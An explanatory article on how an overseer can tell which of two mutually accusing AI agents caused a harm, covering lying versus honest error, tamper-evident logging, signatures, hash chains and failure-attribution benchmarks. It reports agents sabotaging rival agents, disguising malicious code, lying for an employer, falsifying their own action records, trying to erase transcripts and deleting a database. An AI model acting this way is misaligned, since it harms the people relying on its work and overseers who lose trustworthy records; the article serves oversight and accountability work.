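# Deciding between AI agents that accuse each other

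## What a mutual accusation is, and why word against word cannot settle it

A mutual accusation is a dispute in which two AI agents each say that the other caused the same harm. An agent here is a language model that uses tools, such as a terminal or a database, over many steps. For example, an agent asked to find out why payments are failing reads files, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next command, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. When several agents work on the same systems and something breaks, the overseer, meaning the person or organisation that runs the agents, has to find out which one did it. The overseer may decide the dispute or hand it to another party, which may be a language model. Whoever decides which agent to believe is the judge.

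A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, which developers call a harness or scaffold, turns that text into action by passing the model's commands to the terminal or database and feeding the output back. The harness also manages the context window, the limited stretch of text that the model can take into account at any moment. This window serves as the agent's working memory, and instructions, earlier commands and their results must all fit into it. Records are separate from this memory. They are any stored traces of what an agent did or said, such as log entries, messages and file versions. Memory and records can differ, since a log may hold a command that has dropped out of the agent's context window, and an agent may "remember" an event for which no record exists.

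Suppose a company runs two agents on its customer database. The billing agent sends invoices and corrects accounts, and the clean-up agent removes duplicate and outdated entries. Both use the same database login, so their commands arrive under the same name. One day the overseer finds that the customer table has been deleted. The overseer asks both agents what happened, and each says the other deleted it.

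The harm in this example is realistic. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds and then apologised, as Mallett reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (2026). If a second agent had shared its login, Cursor could have blamed that agent instead.

### How agents come to blame each other

Agents can end up in such a conflict without malicious instructions. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Each episode began with three copies of the same model, each on its own virtual machine. A fourth machine held the server side of a program, written in Python. Each agent had to migrate that program to its own target language, different from the other agents' targets, and at the start none knew that the others existed. The researchers ran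 120 four-hour episodes per model.

Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose, although each agent was only following its own instructions. The agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival processes, and deployed malicious code disguised as another agent's. One agent planned to make its Rust program report itself as "typescript" so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would mistake it for that agent's own program. Another planned to disguise its kill script as a system health monitor.

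The endings differed greatly between models. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, which required all three agents to agree to stand down or settle some other way. Most episodes with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force, with one agent locking the others out, or never reached a settlement. In other episodes, all but one of the agents gave up. The 98% figure slightly overstates how peaceful the Mythos 5 runs were, because in some of them an agent first won by force and only later reversed the lockout.

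The experiment does not measure how often agents would lie about who had broken what, because no overseer asked them. But it does show how such an inquiry could go wrong from the start. An agent that found its account disabled could sincerely complain of sabotage and be right about the act but wrong to assume it was hostile. An overseer who relied on the disguised program's label would blame the wrong agent. Where several agents had sabotaged each other, an overseer looking for one culprit would wrongly assume that only one was guilty.

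Training could add a motive for false accusations. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson predicts that rewarding each agent in a group according to how much it seems to have contributed would encourage agents to claim credit deceptively and obscure who did what. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, has no experiment to back this prediction. If it is right, the same reward would also give agents a reason to blame their failures on each other.

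### Lies and honest errors

A lie is a statement that the agent believes is false, so a false denial is not a lie if the agent believes it. To count lies, researchers have to find out what the agent believed, and they have tried more than one method.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a test that checks an agent's knowledge in advance. A model in the role of a customer-service agent is first asked whether a customer is entitled to a refund, given the policy and the customer's file, with no customer present and nothing at stake. The model then talks to the customer, in a setting where its employer would gain from a refusal. This conversation counts only if the model answered the first question correctly, so if it denies a refund it had said was due, ignorance is an unlikely explanation. Across eighteen models,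 agents with this incentive but no instruction to lie still lied in roughly a quarter of the conversations. GPT-5.5 never lied under these conditions, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of its conversations.

The method works only when the agent has no reason to lie. By the time anyone asks who deleted the customer table, the answer has consequences, so the agent that deleted it has a reason to lie.

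*Trilemma* (2026) tests agents that negotiate over staffing on behalf of employees, and looks for the agent's beliefs in its written reasoning. It counts a message as a false claim if the agent noted, before sending it, that the claim was false or that it could not verify it. The second condition is broader than lying in the strict sense, and would cover an agent that accuses another of deleting a table without knowing who did it. The accuser may be innocent, and the accusation may even be correct, but the agent has claimed knowledge it does not have.

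Honest error has several sources, and the most ordinary is a shortened memory. When a session outgrows the context window, the harness replaces the older part with something briefer, usually a summary the model wrote itself, and the agent continues from that. Developers call this compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured what it loses. Agents in the study had to rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. In real sessions with users, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. "Do not touch the customer table" is the kind of instruction that gets lost. Some harnesses also blank out the results of old commands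 but keep the commands. An agent in that state could see that it had once run a clean-up script but could not tell from memory what the script destroyed.

Compaction can also make an agent give a false account of its own work. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) examines a session in which a coding agent found a way to do exactly what its user had asked and chose it, but compaction occurred before it had built anything. The agent then produced a workaround and told the user, wrongly, that the approach it had chosen was impossible. When Woolford and Suzuki reran the session from the same point without compaction, the agent kept to its original plan in all 15 runs, which is good evidence that the shortened memory caused the failure. This is one session with one fairly small model, but users of larger systems report similar problems after compaction, including agents that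 redo finished work or confuse who said what.

Other agents remember things that never happened. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) studied agents that write themselves a note after each failed attempt and read it before the next. In 16 simulated household tasks where the notes had begun to repeat, none of the 121 notes named the right object. One agent, told to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, wrote 14 notes about a tomato and a microwave. These runs used gpt-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old. Agents using the later gpt-4o-mini named the right object every time, so the earlier figure is weak evidence about present-day agents.

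Newer models still write false memories, including false memories of permission, which matter more in a dispute over a deletion. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) had seven models keep a running memory of who was allowed to do what in a company. When a model updated its memory piece by piece, without rereading the full history, the memory came to show false permission for up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests, even though no attacker was involved. Agents working from such a memory then carried out the forbidden action in 99.0% of trials. An agent with a false memory like this could delete a table and say in good faith that it had permission.

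An accusation can also be false without being a lie. The careless accuser in *Trilemma* knows that it is guessing, but another accuser may believe its false charge. Agents in *XYEval* (2026) sometimes treated a user's mistaken suggestion as their own hypothesis, and an agent might adopt somebody else's suspicion in the same way. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a study of falsely accused agents, lists malicious inputs, mistaken collaborators and an agent's own fabricated history as possible sources of the accusation.

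### Four possibilities

With lies and errors separated, a mutual accusation leaves four possibilities.

| Who lies | How this could come about with the customer table |
|---|---|
| Only the billing agent | It deleted the table, knows this, and blames the clean-up agent, which tells the truth. |
| Only the clean-up agent | It deleted the table, knows this, and blames the billing agent, which tells the truth. |
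| Both | Each deleted part of the data and puts the whole loss on the other. Or a third party deleted the table, and each agent falsely claims to have seen the other do it. |
| Neither | One agent deleted the table and no longer has any memory of it. Or a third party deleted it, and each agent sincerely suspects the other. |

Who lied and who caused the harm are separate questions. A billing agent that had no part in deleting the table might still falsely claim to have seen the clean-up agent working on it, in order to be believed. The overseer needs the first answer to decide how far to trust each agent in future, and the second to repair the fault.

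Two agents can accuse each other without either one lying, so the table needs more than its first two rows. Suppose a faulty script deleted the customer table. The billing agent finds no deletion in its memory, knows of only one other agent with the login, and concludes that the other agent did it. The clean-up agent reasons the same way, so both accusations are sincere but false.

A judge who must say which of two agents is lying will name one even when neither is. If neither agent lies in a share *r* of disputes, at least that share of verdicts will wrongly call an honest agent a liar, however good the judge is at detecting lies. If *r* is one in five, a judge who is right in all the remaining disputes will still be wrong 20% of the time.

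So the overseer has to establish that exactly one agent is lying before asking which. This requires evidence that the accusations themselves don't provide. The overseer must show that one of the two agents, and nothing else with access to the database, made the deletion. The overseer must also show that the agent responsible still had the deletion in its memory when it denied it, since otherwise the denial may be an honest mistake, and that the other agent didn't make up any part of its account.

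### What an accusation is worth

Suppose the overseer has done this work and is certain that one of the two agents deleted the table and is lying about it. Their accusations against each other still barely help the overseer tell which one it was.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if one agent is guilty, divided by its probability if the other is. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the evidence. If the billing agent and the clean-up agent were equally likely to be guilty, a ratio of 10 against the billing agent makes it ten times as likely to be guilty as the clean-up agent. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

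The likelihood ratio for the billing agent's accusation, taken alone, is *g*/*h*, where *g* is the probability that a guilty agent accuses the other and *h* is the probability that an innocent agent does. An innocent agent accuses because it knows it did not delete the table and can see who else might have. A guilty agent that wants to escape blame needs another culprit, and the only other agent on the login is the obvious choice. So *g* will be close to *h*. If, say, 90% of innocent agents and 80% of guilty ones would accuse, the ratio is 0.89, and the probability that the billing agent is guilty falls from 50% to 47%.

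The counter-accusation cancels even this small gain. If the billing agent is guilty, the probability of hearing both accusations is *g* × *h*, the chance that a guilty agent accuses times the chance that an innocent one does. If the clean-up agent is guilty, the probability is *h* × *g*, which is the same, so the ratio is 1 and the odds return to even. This holds for any values of *g* and *h*, provided that they are the same for both agents and that neither agent has heard the other's answer. Once an agent has heard itself accused, it has a reason to accuse the other in return whether or not it is guilty, so the judge learns even less from its reply.

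It is reasonable to start by assuming that two copies of one model behave alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents running the same model independently gave a branch of their code the same name. Agents with different tasks and histories will differ more than that, and agents running different models will differ even more.

If the agents differ in how often they accuse, word against word can in principle favour one side. Suppose each agent accuses the other in 90% of cases when innocent, but a guilty billing agent does so in only 5% of cases and a guilty clean-up agent in 50%. A mutual accusation is then ten times as likely if the clean-up agent is guilty as if the billing agent is. The lying rates in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* are a poor substitute for *g*, although their wide spread makes this method look practicable.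 They come from agents that denied customers their due for an employer's benefit and had no misdeed of their own to hide. Even there, the same model's rate varied sharply from one line of business to another.

Even with better measurements, a ratio based only on the two models' reputations would be the same in every dispute between them. The overseer would always blame the clean-up agent, even when the billing agent had deleted the table. To do better, the overseer needs evidence that depends on what happened in the particular incident, such as a time, command or file that one agent names and the overseer can check against the records.

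## Keeping records that show which agent acted

The overseer can check a time, command or file against the records only if they show which agent was responsible. The agents share a login on the customer database, so its records don't show which of them acted. The overseer therefore has to prepare before a dispute arises.

### A separate login for each agent

If the billing agent connects to the database as "billing" and the clean-up agent as "clean-up", the database records which login was used to delete the customer table. Separate logins also let the overseer limit what each agent may do. If the billing login has no right to delete tables, the billing agent cannot have used that login to delete one, even if the clean-up agent says it did.

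*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposed common rules for such identities to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The February 2026 version required every agent to have a unique identifier that stays the same for as long as the identity exists. The July version listed seven things that audit entries must record, including the agent's identifier, the tool or resource, the action requested, and the time and a correlation identifier. Different systems attach the same correlation identifier to a request, so an investigator can match an entry in an agent's log with the corresponding entry in the database's log.

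Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that the list covers the action requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. This gap matters for disputes because an entry could show that the clean-up agent requested a deletion in the database without showing whether it deleted the customer table or a single duplicate row.

A login shows which credentials someone used, but an agent that can read the other's password can act under the other's name, much as the agents in Anthropic's experiment disguised their code as another agent's. In July Kasselman and colleagues clarified that the language model should have no access to the agent's credentials. The harness can keep the password and add it to each request without exposing it to the model. But this gives little protection if both harnesses run on one machine where either agent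 can read every file.

Logins also show little about work that one agent hands to another. If the clean-up agent asks the billing agent to delete a table, the database log holds only the billing agent's name. Anita Srinivasan, in a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, writes that such exchanges are typically unlogged and hard to reconstruct. Srinivasan proposes recording, for each handoff, which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) adds that the order matters, because the harm comes from a sequence of steps: what the agent looked up, which rule the software checked, which person the agent consulted, and where the command ran.

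### Recording where the agent cannot write

Agents try to falsify their records. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had given a hacking test found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts from this incident. In roughly 7% of them, an agent falsified part of the record of its own actions. The falsifications the investigators found were small tests, but the investigators expected that the AI classifiers they used had missed some.

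Judging by their written reasoning, these agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer, not people. An agent that expects to be blamed for a deleted table would have a similar motive to deceive.

Some agents also wanted to erase what was already in their transcripts. They realised they could edit or delete the logs on their own machines, but correctly concluded that these were not the authoritative copies. METR found no evidence that any agent had changed its past transcript by July 13, the end of the period under investigation, although a successful attempt might have left no trace. Keeping the transcripts out of the agents' reach therefore seems to have protected existing entries, but it did not stop agents from getting false information into later ones.

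The overseer therefore needs to record actions at a point the agent can't bypass, in a log it can't edit. The database server is a good place to record deletions from the customer table, because deletion commands have to pass through it and neither agent needs permission to write to its log. A gateway between the agents' machines and the internet can record emails and web requests in the same way.

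Few agent systems come with such a record. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen software frameworks for agents and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. In each case the harness wrote the only account of what happened, and that account can have unintended gaps. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, saved records that lacked some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. It had rejected the replies containing those calls, and it recorded neither the replies nor the rejections.

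Careful reading does not make up for a poor record. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records and asked models and people to identify the altered ones. The best model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the untouched ones. A panel of twenty people flagged 37% and 10%, respectively.

One remedy is to keep a second log outside the harness, recording activity at two points that no harness can avoid. One part of the log records everything that passes between the harness and the model, and the other records every process that starts and every file that changes. Comparing this log with the harness's own shows which events are missing from the harness's log and which entries are false. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records.

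The log needs both parts because a harness can also give the model false information. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues had a harness change the output of any failing test to a pass before the model saw it. The exchange between harness and model then contained the same falsehood as the harness's record. The other part of the log held the test's exit code, a number that signals success or failure, which revealed the false output in all 11 runs where a test failed.

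These results are encouraging but only indirectly relevant to a dispute between two agents. Each run lasted at most seven minutes and had only one agent, so the experiment did not test whether someone could use an outside log to tell apart two agents that share a machine.

An outside log can also clear an agent, if it is complete. Zhao states that a permission's absence from a log counts as evidence only if the log should contain it and is complete for the relevant period. The same applies to deletions. If the database log shows no deletion by the billing login, this helps clear the billing agent only if the log ran without interruption and nobody could have destroyed the table another way, such as by deleting the files that store it.

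### Signed messages

The database log records commands, but a dispute may also depend on which agent told the other to do what. A digital signature identifies who sent a message. Each agent's harness holds a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. The harness computes the signature from the message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check it. If someone changes even one character of the message, the check fails.

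Suppose the clean-up agent tells the billing agent that it has backed up the customer table and that the billing agent can now delete it. A valid signature on the message shows that the holder of the clean-up agent's key sent it, so the billing agent did not invent the message unless it had obtained that key. The signature does not show that a backup exists or that the billing agent received the message. To prove receipt, the clean-up agent needs a signed acknowledgement from the billing agent.

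Signatures are just as useful for permissions. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol found that agents can form false memories of having permission, and an overseer can check those memories against a signed permission. Zhao constructs a case in which a firm requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment. A separate server issues each approval as a signed permission that identifies the recipient and the attachment. For one email, the server logged the approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the email at 10:02:14, and the mail gateway logged its delivery at 10:02:15, all with the same recipient and attachment. Because three systems wrote these entries separately, a single dishonest agent could not have produced them all.

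For another email in the same case, the only record of approval is a confirmation from the agent's chat window, under the user's name. The server's log contains no permission for that email. If the log is complete, the email broke the firm's rule, even though the agent's own record makes it look approved.

A permission can also be genuine and still not cover what the agent did. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a signed record tied to the exact request sent after authorisation. With such a record, an agent that had permission to delete one duplicate row could not later use that permission to justify deleting the whole table.

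### Hash chains

Signatures protect individual messages, but they do not stop someone from removing a signed message from a log or changing the order. A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length, called its hash, and a good one makes it practically impossible to find two texts with the same hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry itself and the previous hash:

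hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ eₖ)

Here eₖ is entry number *k*, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins the two parts. The chain starts from a publicly known value, h₀.

A toy hash function is simple enough to calculate by hand. Each entry has a code number, and its hash is the last two digits of 7 times the previous hash plus that code. The starting value is 5. Suppose someone alters the second entry to blame the billing agent, which changes its code from 35 to 36.

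| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the alteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Billing agent reads the customer table (code 12) | 7 × 5 + 12 = 47 | 47 |
| 2. Clean-up agent deletes the customer table (code 35), altered to "Billing agent deletes the customer table" (code 36) | 7 × 47 + 35 = 364, so 64 | 7 × 47 + 36 = 365, so 65 |
| 3. Billing agent reports an error (code 21) | 7 × 64 + 21 = 469, so 69 | 7 × 65 + 21 = 476, so 76 |

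If the forger changes only the text of the second entry, its stored hash is still 64. Anyone who recalculates it gets 65 and knows something is wrong. If the forger also replaces the 64 with 65, the mismatch moves to the third entry, where the stored hash is 69 but the calculation now gives 76. To make the chain consistent again, the forger has to replace every later hash as well. Then only someone who kept the original final hash of 69 can show that the log has changed.

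With the toy function, the forger could look for a false entry that also produces 64. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that keeps an audit log for agents on a separate machine, uses SHA-256 and also gives each entry a sequence number. When its checking program finds a break in the chain, it can distinguish between a missing entry, a changed entry, and a wrong link to the previous entry.

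Logs often contain personal data that a company must eventually erase, which seems to conflict with a chain that reveals every change. *aiAuthZ* avoids the conflict by computing each entry's hash from a digest (itself a hash) of the sensitive content, instead of from the content. The company can then erase the content, keep the digest, and still verify the chain. It can also still prove that a decision took place and what it was.

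A hash chain reveals changes made to entries after they are logged, but it cannot show that the entries were true. If the first entry is false, the later hashes still match. If nobody logged the deletion, the remaining entries still form a valid chain. Cutting off the end of the log also leaves a valid chain, so the cut goes undetected unless another party knows how long the log was.

Dai and colleagues used aider, a coding tool, to demonstrate the problem. They gave it a hash chain and made it write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

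### A copy that somebody else holds

Someone with full control of a log can rewrite it and recalculate every hash, so the overseer should regularly send the latest hash to a party that neither agent can influence. If someone later changes the entries that hash covers, the recalculated hash won't match the saved one. Changes to entries added since the last hash was sent can still go unnoticed, so sending hashes more often leaves fewer entries unprotected. A hash can't restore lost entries, so recovering them requires the outside party to keep a copy of the whole log.

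How independent this party needs to be depends on who has to trust the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log kept within the operator's own systems still requires everyone to trust the operator. A company may accept this when the dispute is between two of its own agents, as long as neither agent has administrator access to where the copies are stored. If the agents belong to different companies, each company has a reason to distrust a log that the other controls.

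The company that provides the language model may already have a suitable copy of part of the record. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their own outside log exactly. Such copies show what the harness sent to the model and what the model replied, but not whether the harness then carried out the command. An overseer who runs a model on their own computers has no provider to get copies from.

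An outside copy also helps against an agent that keeps two logs. Suppose each agent's harness keeps its own signed log, and the clean-up agent has gained control of its harness. The clean-up agent shows the overseer a log whose second entry records the removal of a few duplicates. It shows the billing agent's developer a log whose second entry records the deletion of the customer table on the billing agent's instructions. The two logs share a first entry and each is a valid chain, so the overseer and the developer won't notice the conflict as long as each looks at only one log.

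They can find out by comparing the signed hashes they received. In the toy example, the overseer might hold a signed statement giving the second entry's hash as 64, while the developer holds one giving it as 65. An honest log has only one second entry, so the two statements together prove that whoever controls the clean-up agent's key has kept two versions, but not which version is true, if either is.

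### PeerReview

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) combined signatures, hash chains and comparison in *PeerReview*, a system for networks of machines that cannot rely on each other. Their earlier paper, *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, uses the phrase "he-said-she-said situations" for cases where two machines accuse each other of having failed. PeerReview treats a machine as correct if it follows the agreed protocol and as faulty if it does not, whether the cause is a broken disk or a dishonest owner.

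Every machine has a signing key and keeps its own hash-chained log of everything it sends and receives. Other machines are responsible for checking that log. The paper calls them witnesses, but they work more like auditors, since they don't testify about what they saw. The system works in five steps.

1. Before a machine sends a message, it enters the message in its log. It then sends the message together with a signed hash of the entry. The receiver checks the signature, logs the message, and returns a signed hash of its own entry. Each side now has proof that the other logged the exchange.
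2. The machines pass on the signed hashes they have received to the sender's auditors. The auditors ask the sender for the matching stretch of its log and recalculate the chain. If the signed hashes do not all fit on a single chain, the sender has altered its log or kept more than one.
3. The auditors run a reference copy of the machine's software, feed it the inputs from the log, and compare its outputs with the logged ones. Any difference proves that the machine did not follow the protocol.
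4. If a machine fails to acknowledge a message or hand over its log, the complaining machine gives its evidence to the auditors, who forward the demand. Until the machine answers, they treat it as suspected.
5. The other machines collect the evidence and the open demands from the auditors and check these themselves, so that all correct machines eventually reach the same conclusion.

PeerReview distinguishes exposed machines from suspected ones. To expose a machine, another machine must have proof of misbehaviour that anyone can verify, such as two signed hashes that cannot belong to the same log. Suspicion means only that the machine has not answered. It may be hiding something, but it may also be slow or have a bad connection, and the suspicion ends once it answers.

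Because of this distinction, Haeberlen and colleagues can guarantee that no correct machine ever exposes another correct machine, and that no correct machine remains under suspicion forever. The guarantee about faulty machines is weaker. If a machine breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct machine, every correct machine will eventually expose or permanently suspect either that machine or an accomplice that passed on the effects.

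Suppose machine A says that B ignored its request, and B says that A never sent one. A gives the signed request to B's auditors, who forward it to B. If B is working correctly, it can accept the request now or resend its earlier acknowledgement. Either response ends the suspicion, and no one has to decide whose account was true. If A instead accuses B of sending a forbidden message, A has to produce that message with B's signature, which it cannot do if B never signed one.

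The guarantee assumes that nobody can forge a correct machine's signature and that the software is deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same outputs from the same starting state and inputs. It also assumes that each faulty machine has at least one correct auditor. Without one, the machine's faults may go undetected, but correct machines are still not at risk of being exposed as faulty.

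Language models usually don't meet the requirement of determinism. A model may produce different words or a different command when run twice on the same input, so a mismatch during replay proves nothing. A system could avoid this problem by logging each of the model's replies as an input and replaying only the harness and the database software. The replay could then prove that a harness had carried out a command the model never gave, but not that the model was wrong to give a command or that it had lied.

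PeerReview would also miss harmful acts that the rules allow. If the protocol permits the clean-up agent to delete tables, deleting the customer table is not a fault, however much damage it causes. PeerReview cannot show whether a machine reports its observations truthfully, either. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale, which nobody could detect without another station nearby or a satellite image. Similarly, if an agent falsely claimed to have seen the other delete a table, PeerReview could prove that the agent made the claim and that nobody changed it afterwards, but the overseer would still have to compare the claim with evidence from elsewhere.

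### Preserving the evidence after an accusation

Once one agent accuses the other, the overseer should pause both and copy the database log, the harness logs, the files on each agent's machine, and each agent's context window. The context windows are the most urgent, because compaction may soon replace them with summaries. Without the originals, the overseer may never learn whether the agent responsible still had the deletion in its context when it denied responsibility.

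Pausing an agent is safer than shutting it down, since ending a session may discard what the agent had in memory. Restarts carry a similar risk. In the systems METR investigated, a reset of an agent's container (the isolated environment it worked in) erased recent transcript entries and returned the agent's memory to an earlier state.

After copying the records, the overseer can withdraw both agents' logins so neither can change anything else. The pause has to cover both because the overseer does not yet know which one is at fault. Invoices will stop going out while the billing agent is paused. If an outside party holds a hash of the copies, the overseer can later show that nobody changed them during the inquiry.

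Freezing preserves the state at the time of copying, including any earlier tampering. The guilty agent may have had hours between the deletion and the first accusation to edit whatever it could reach. Freezing also can't recover records that no longer exist. In Zhao's constructed case, a storage migration destroys an hour of the approval server's log, and nobody can determine whether one of the emails had permission. The overseer should therefore suspend any automatic deletion of old logs. Haeberlen and colleagues recommend keeping logs for at least some months, because evidence of a fault may surface late.

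### Standards and legal duties

Standards for agent records are still at the draft stage. In September 2026 an IETF working group took over Kasselman and colleagues' proposal and replaced it with its own draft. Under this draft, audit records "MUST be tamper-evident", but Zhao notes that such a requirement applies only to those who implement the draft and creates no legal duty. The draft also leaves each organisation to decide what its agents may do, so an overseer must still write down the rules before anyone can use the log to show that an agent broke them. Another IETF draft, *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), builds on existing standards for identity and delegation to carry audit information with agents' requests.

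Srinivasan notes that the US standards agency NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 and made agent identity a research priority. Srinivasan also cites OpenTelemetry, a project that develops common formats for monitoring software and has published conventions for recording agents' actions and tool calls, and a governance framework for agents that Singapore launched in January 2026. In Srinivasan's view, a law requiring anyone to use these tools is missing.

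The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring records that show which agent acted. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risky situations and to monitor the system in use, but they do not have to show which of several agents acted. The article lists specific contents only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must identify the people who verified the results.

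These duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026. According to its recitals, compliance had been harder than expected because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. An agent that only sends invoices or removes duplicates would probably fall outside both groups.

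The EU AI Act will also require providers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months (Article 19), and organisations that use the systems to do the same (Article 26). Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control, so if the decisive entry is in an outside database service's log, these articles do not oblige the company whose agents are in dispute to obtain or preserve it.

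California's law AB 316, in force since January 2026, addresses liability rather than record-keeping. It prevents companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by saying that the AI caused the harm on its own. Srinivasan points out that the law does not settle who is responsible when several companies' systems interact. If one company had built the billing agent and another the clean-up agent, neither could use that defense, but each could still argue that the other's agent had deleted the table.

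## Reconstructing what happened from the records

Once the overseer has copied the records, someone has to work out from them which action destroyed the customer table. Researchers call this failure attribution, which means finding the agent and the step that caused a group of agents to fail. Most of these researchers want to repair faulty systems rather than settle disputes, but their benchmarks are the best available measure of how well a language model can find the responsible agent in a log.

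### The decisive error

Most of this research uses a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* A run is a sequence of steps, with exactly one agent acting at each step. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Now suppose agent *i* made a mistake at step *t*. Replace that action with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the later steps follow from the change. Call the new run τ′. The mistake is decisive if

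Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0,

which means that correcting it would have turned failure into success. If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest counts, and the agent that made it is the one responsible.

Suppose the billing agent falsely reports at step 40 that it has backed up the customer table. At step 55 the clean-up agent deletes the table, intending to rebuild it from the backup. Both errors are decisive, because the data would have survived if the billing agent had made the backup or the clean-up agent had not deleted the table. Step 40 came first, so under the definition, the billing agent is to blame, even though the clean-up agent gave the command to delete the table.

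*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule, under which an early mistake is the decisive error only if no later agent had the explicit job of catching it. If the clean-up agent was told to check every backup before deleting anything, the decisive error moves to step 55. Neither rule depends on whether anyone lied, so the decisive error is the same whether the billing agent invented the backup or misremembered it.

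Often both agents contributed to the failure. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) had several solver agents work on school mathematics problems in parallel and another agent combine their answers. In 95–98% of the failures, a solver had made an error and the combining agent had failed in its duty to deal with it. They also examined the failures Zhang and colleagues had collected. In 58.7% of those, an agent with a checking or coordinating role had stayed silent through the decisive error, and the label attributed the error to a different agent.

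In some cases, the definition also leaves no decisive action. If both agents send a command to delete the table in the same second, correcting either command alone would not save it, so neither is decisive. Du and Chen grade responsibility in such cases. They count the actions that would have to change together to prevent the harm, add any that must be held fixed for the test to work, and divide 1 by the total. Here two commands would have to change, so each agent gets ½. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a harder case, in which the harm comes from many actions that were each reasonable. No single action is decisive, and only the group as a whole can be held responsible.

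### Finding the culprit by reading

Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When from 184 failed runs by 127 systems of agents. The agents were trying to answer real-world questions, for example by searching the web. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, whose runs lasted at most ten steps. The other 58 runs came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and some had more than a hundred steps. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run, and were unsure about 15–30% of their first labels.

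GPT-4o then looked for the agent and step at fault in three ways. In the first, it read the whole log at once and named an agent and a step. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first it considered a mistake. In the third, it decided which half of the log contained the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on until one step was left. The table averages the results over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original question.

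| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The often-quoted accuracies of 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the step come from different methods. The 53.5% comes from giving a model the whole log at once. This lets it compare the agents' behaviour, but it has trouble finding one step in a long text, and did worse at this than random choice. The 14.2% comes from a model that reads the log step by step, which examines each step more closely but has to decide before seeing how the run ends. All three methods got almost no steps right in the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps. But in the Magentic-One logs, the model given the whole log came within five steps of the right one 43% of the time, which would at least give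 a human investigator a place to start.

Accuracy has since improved a good deal. In *Where Did It All Go Wrong?*, Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac (2025) had several copies of a model analyse each log under different instructions, such as to be sceptical or to focus on details, and then vote. This identified the right agent in about 68% of cases and the right step in 27–28%. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) traced each failure backwards through the log to see where the error entered and how it spread. Over the whole dataset, their method found the right agent in about 69% of cases and the right step in about 45%, without being given the correct answers.

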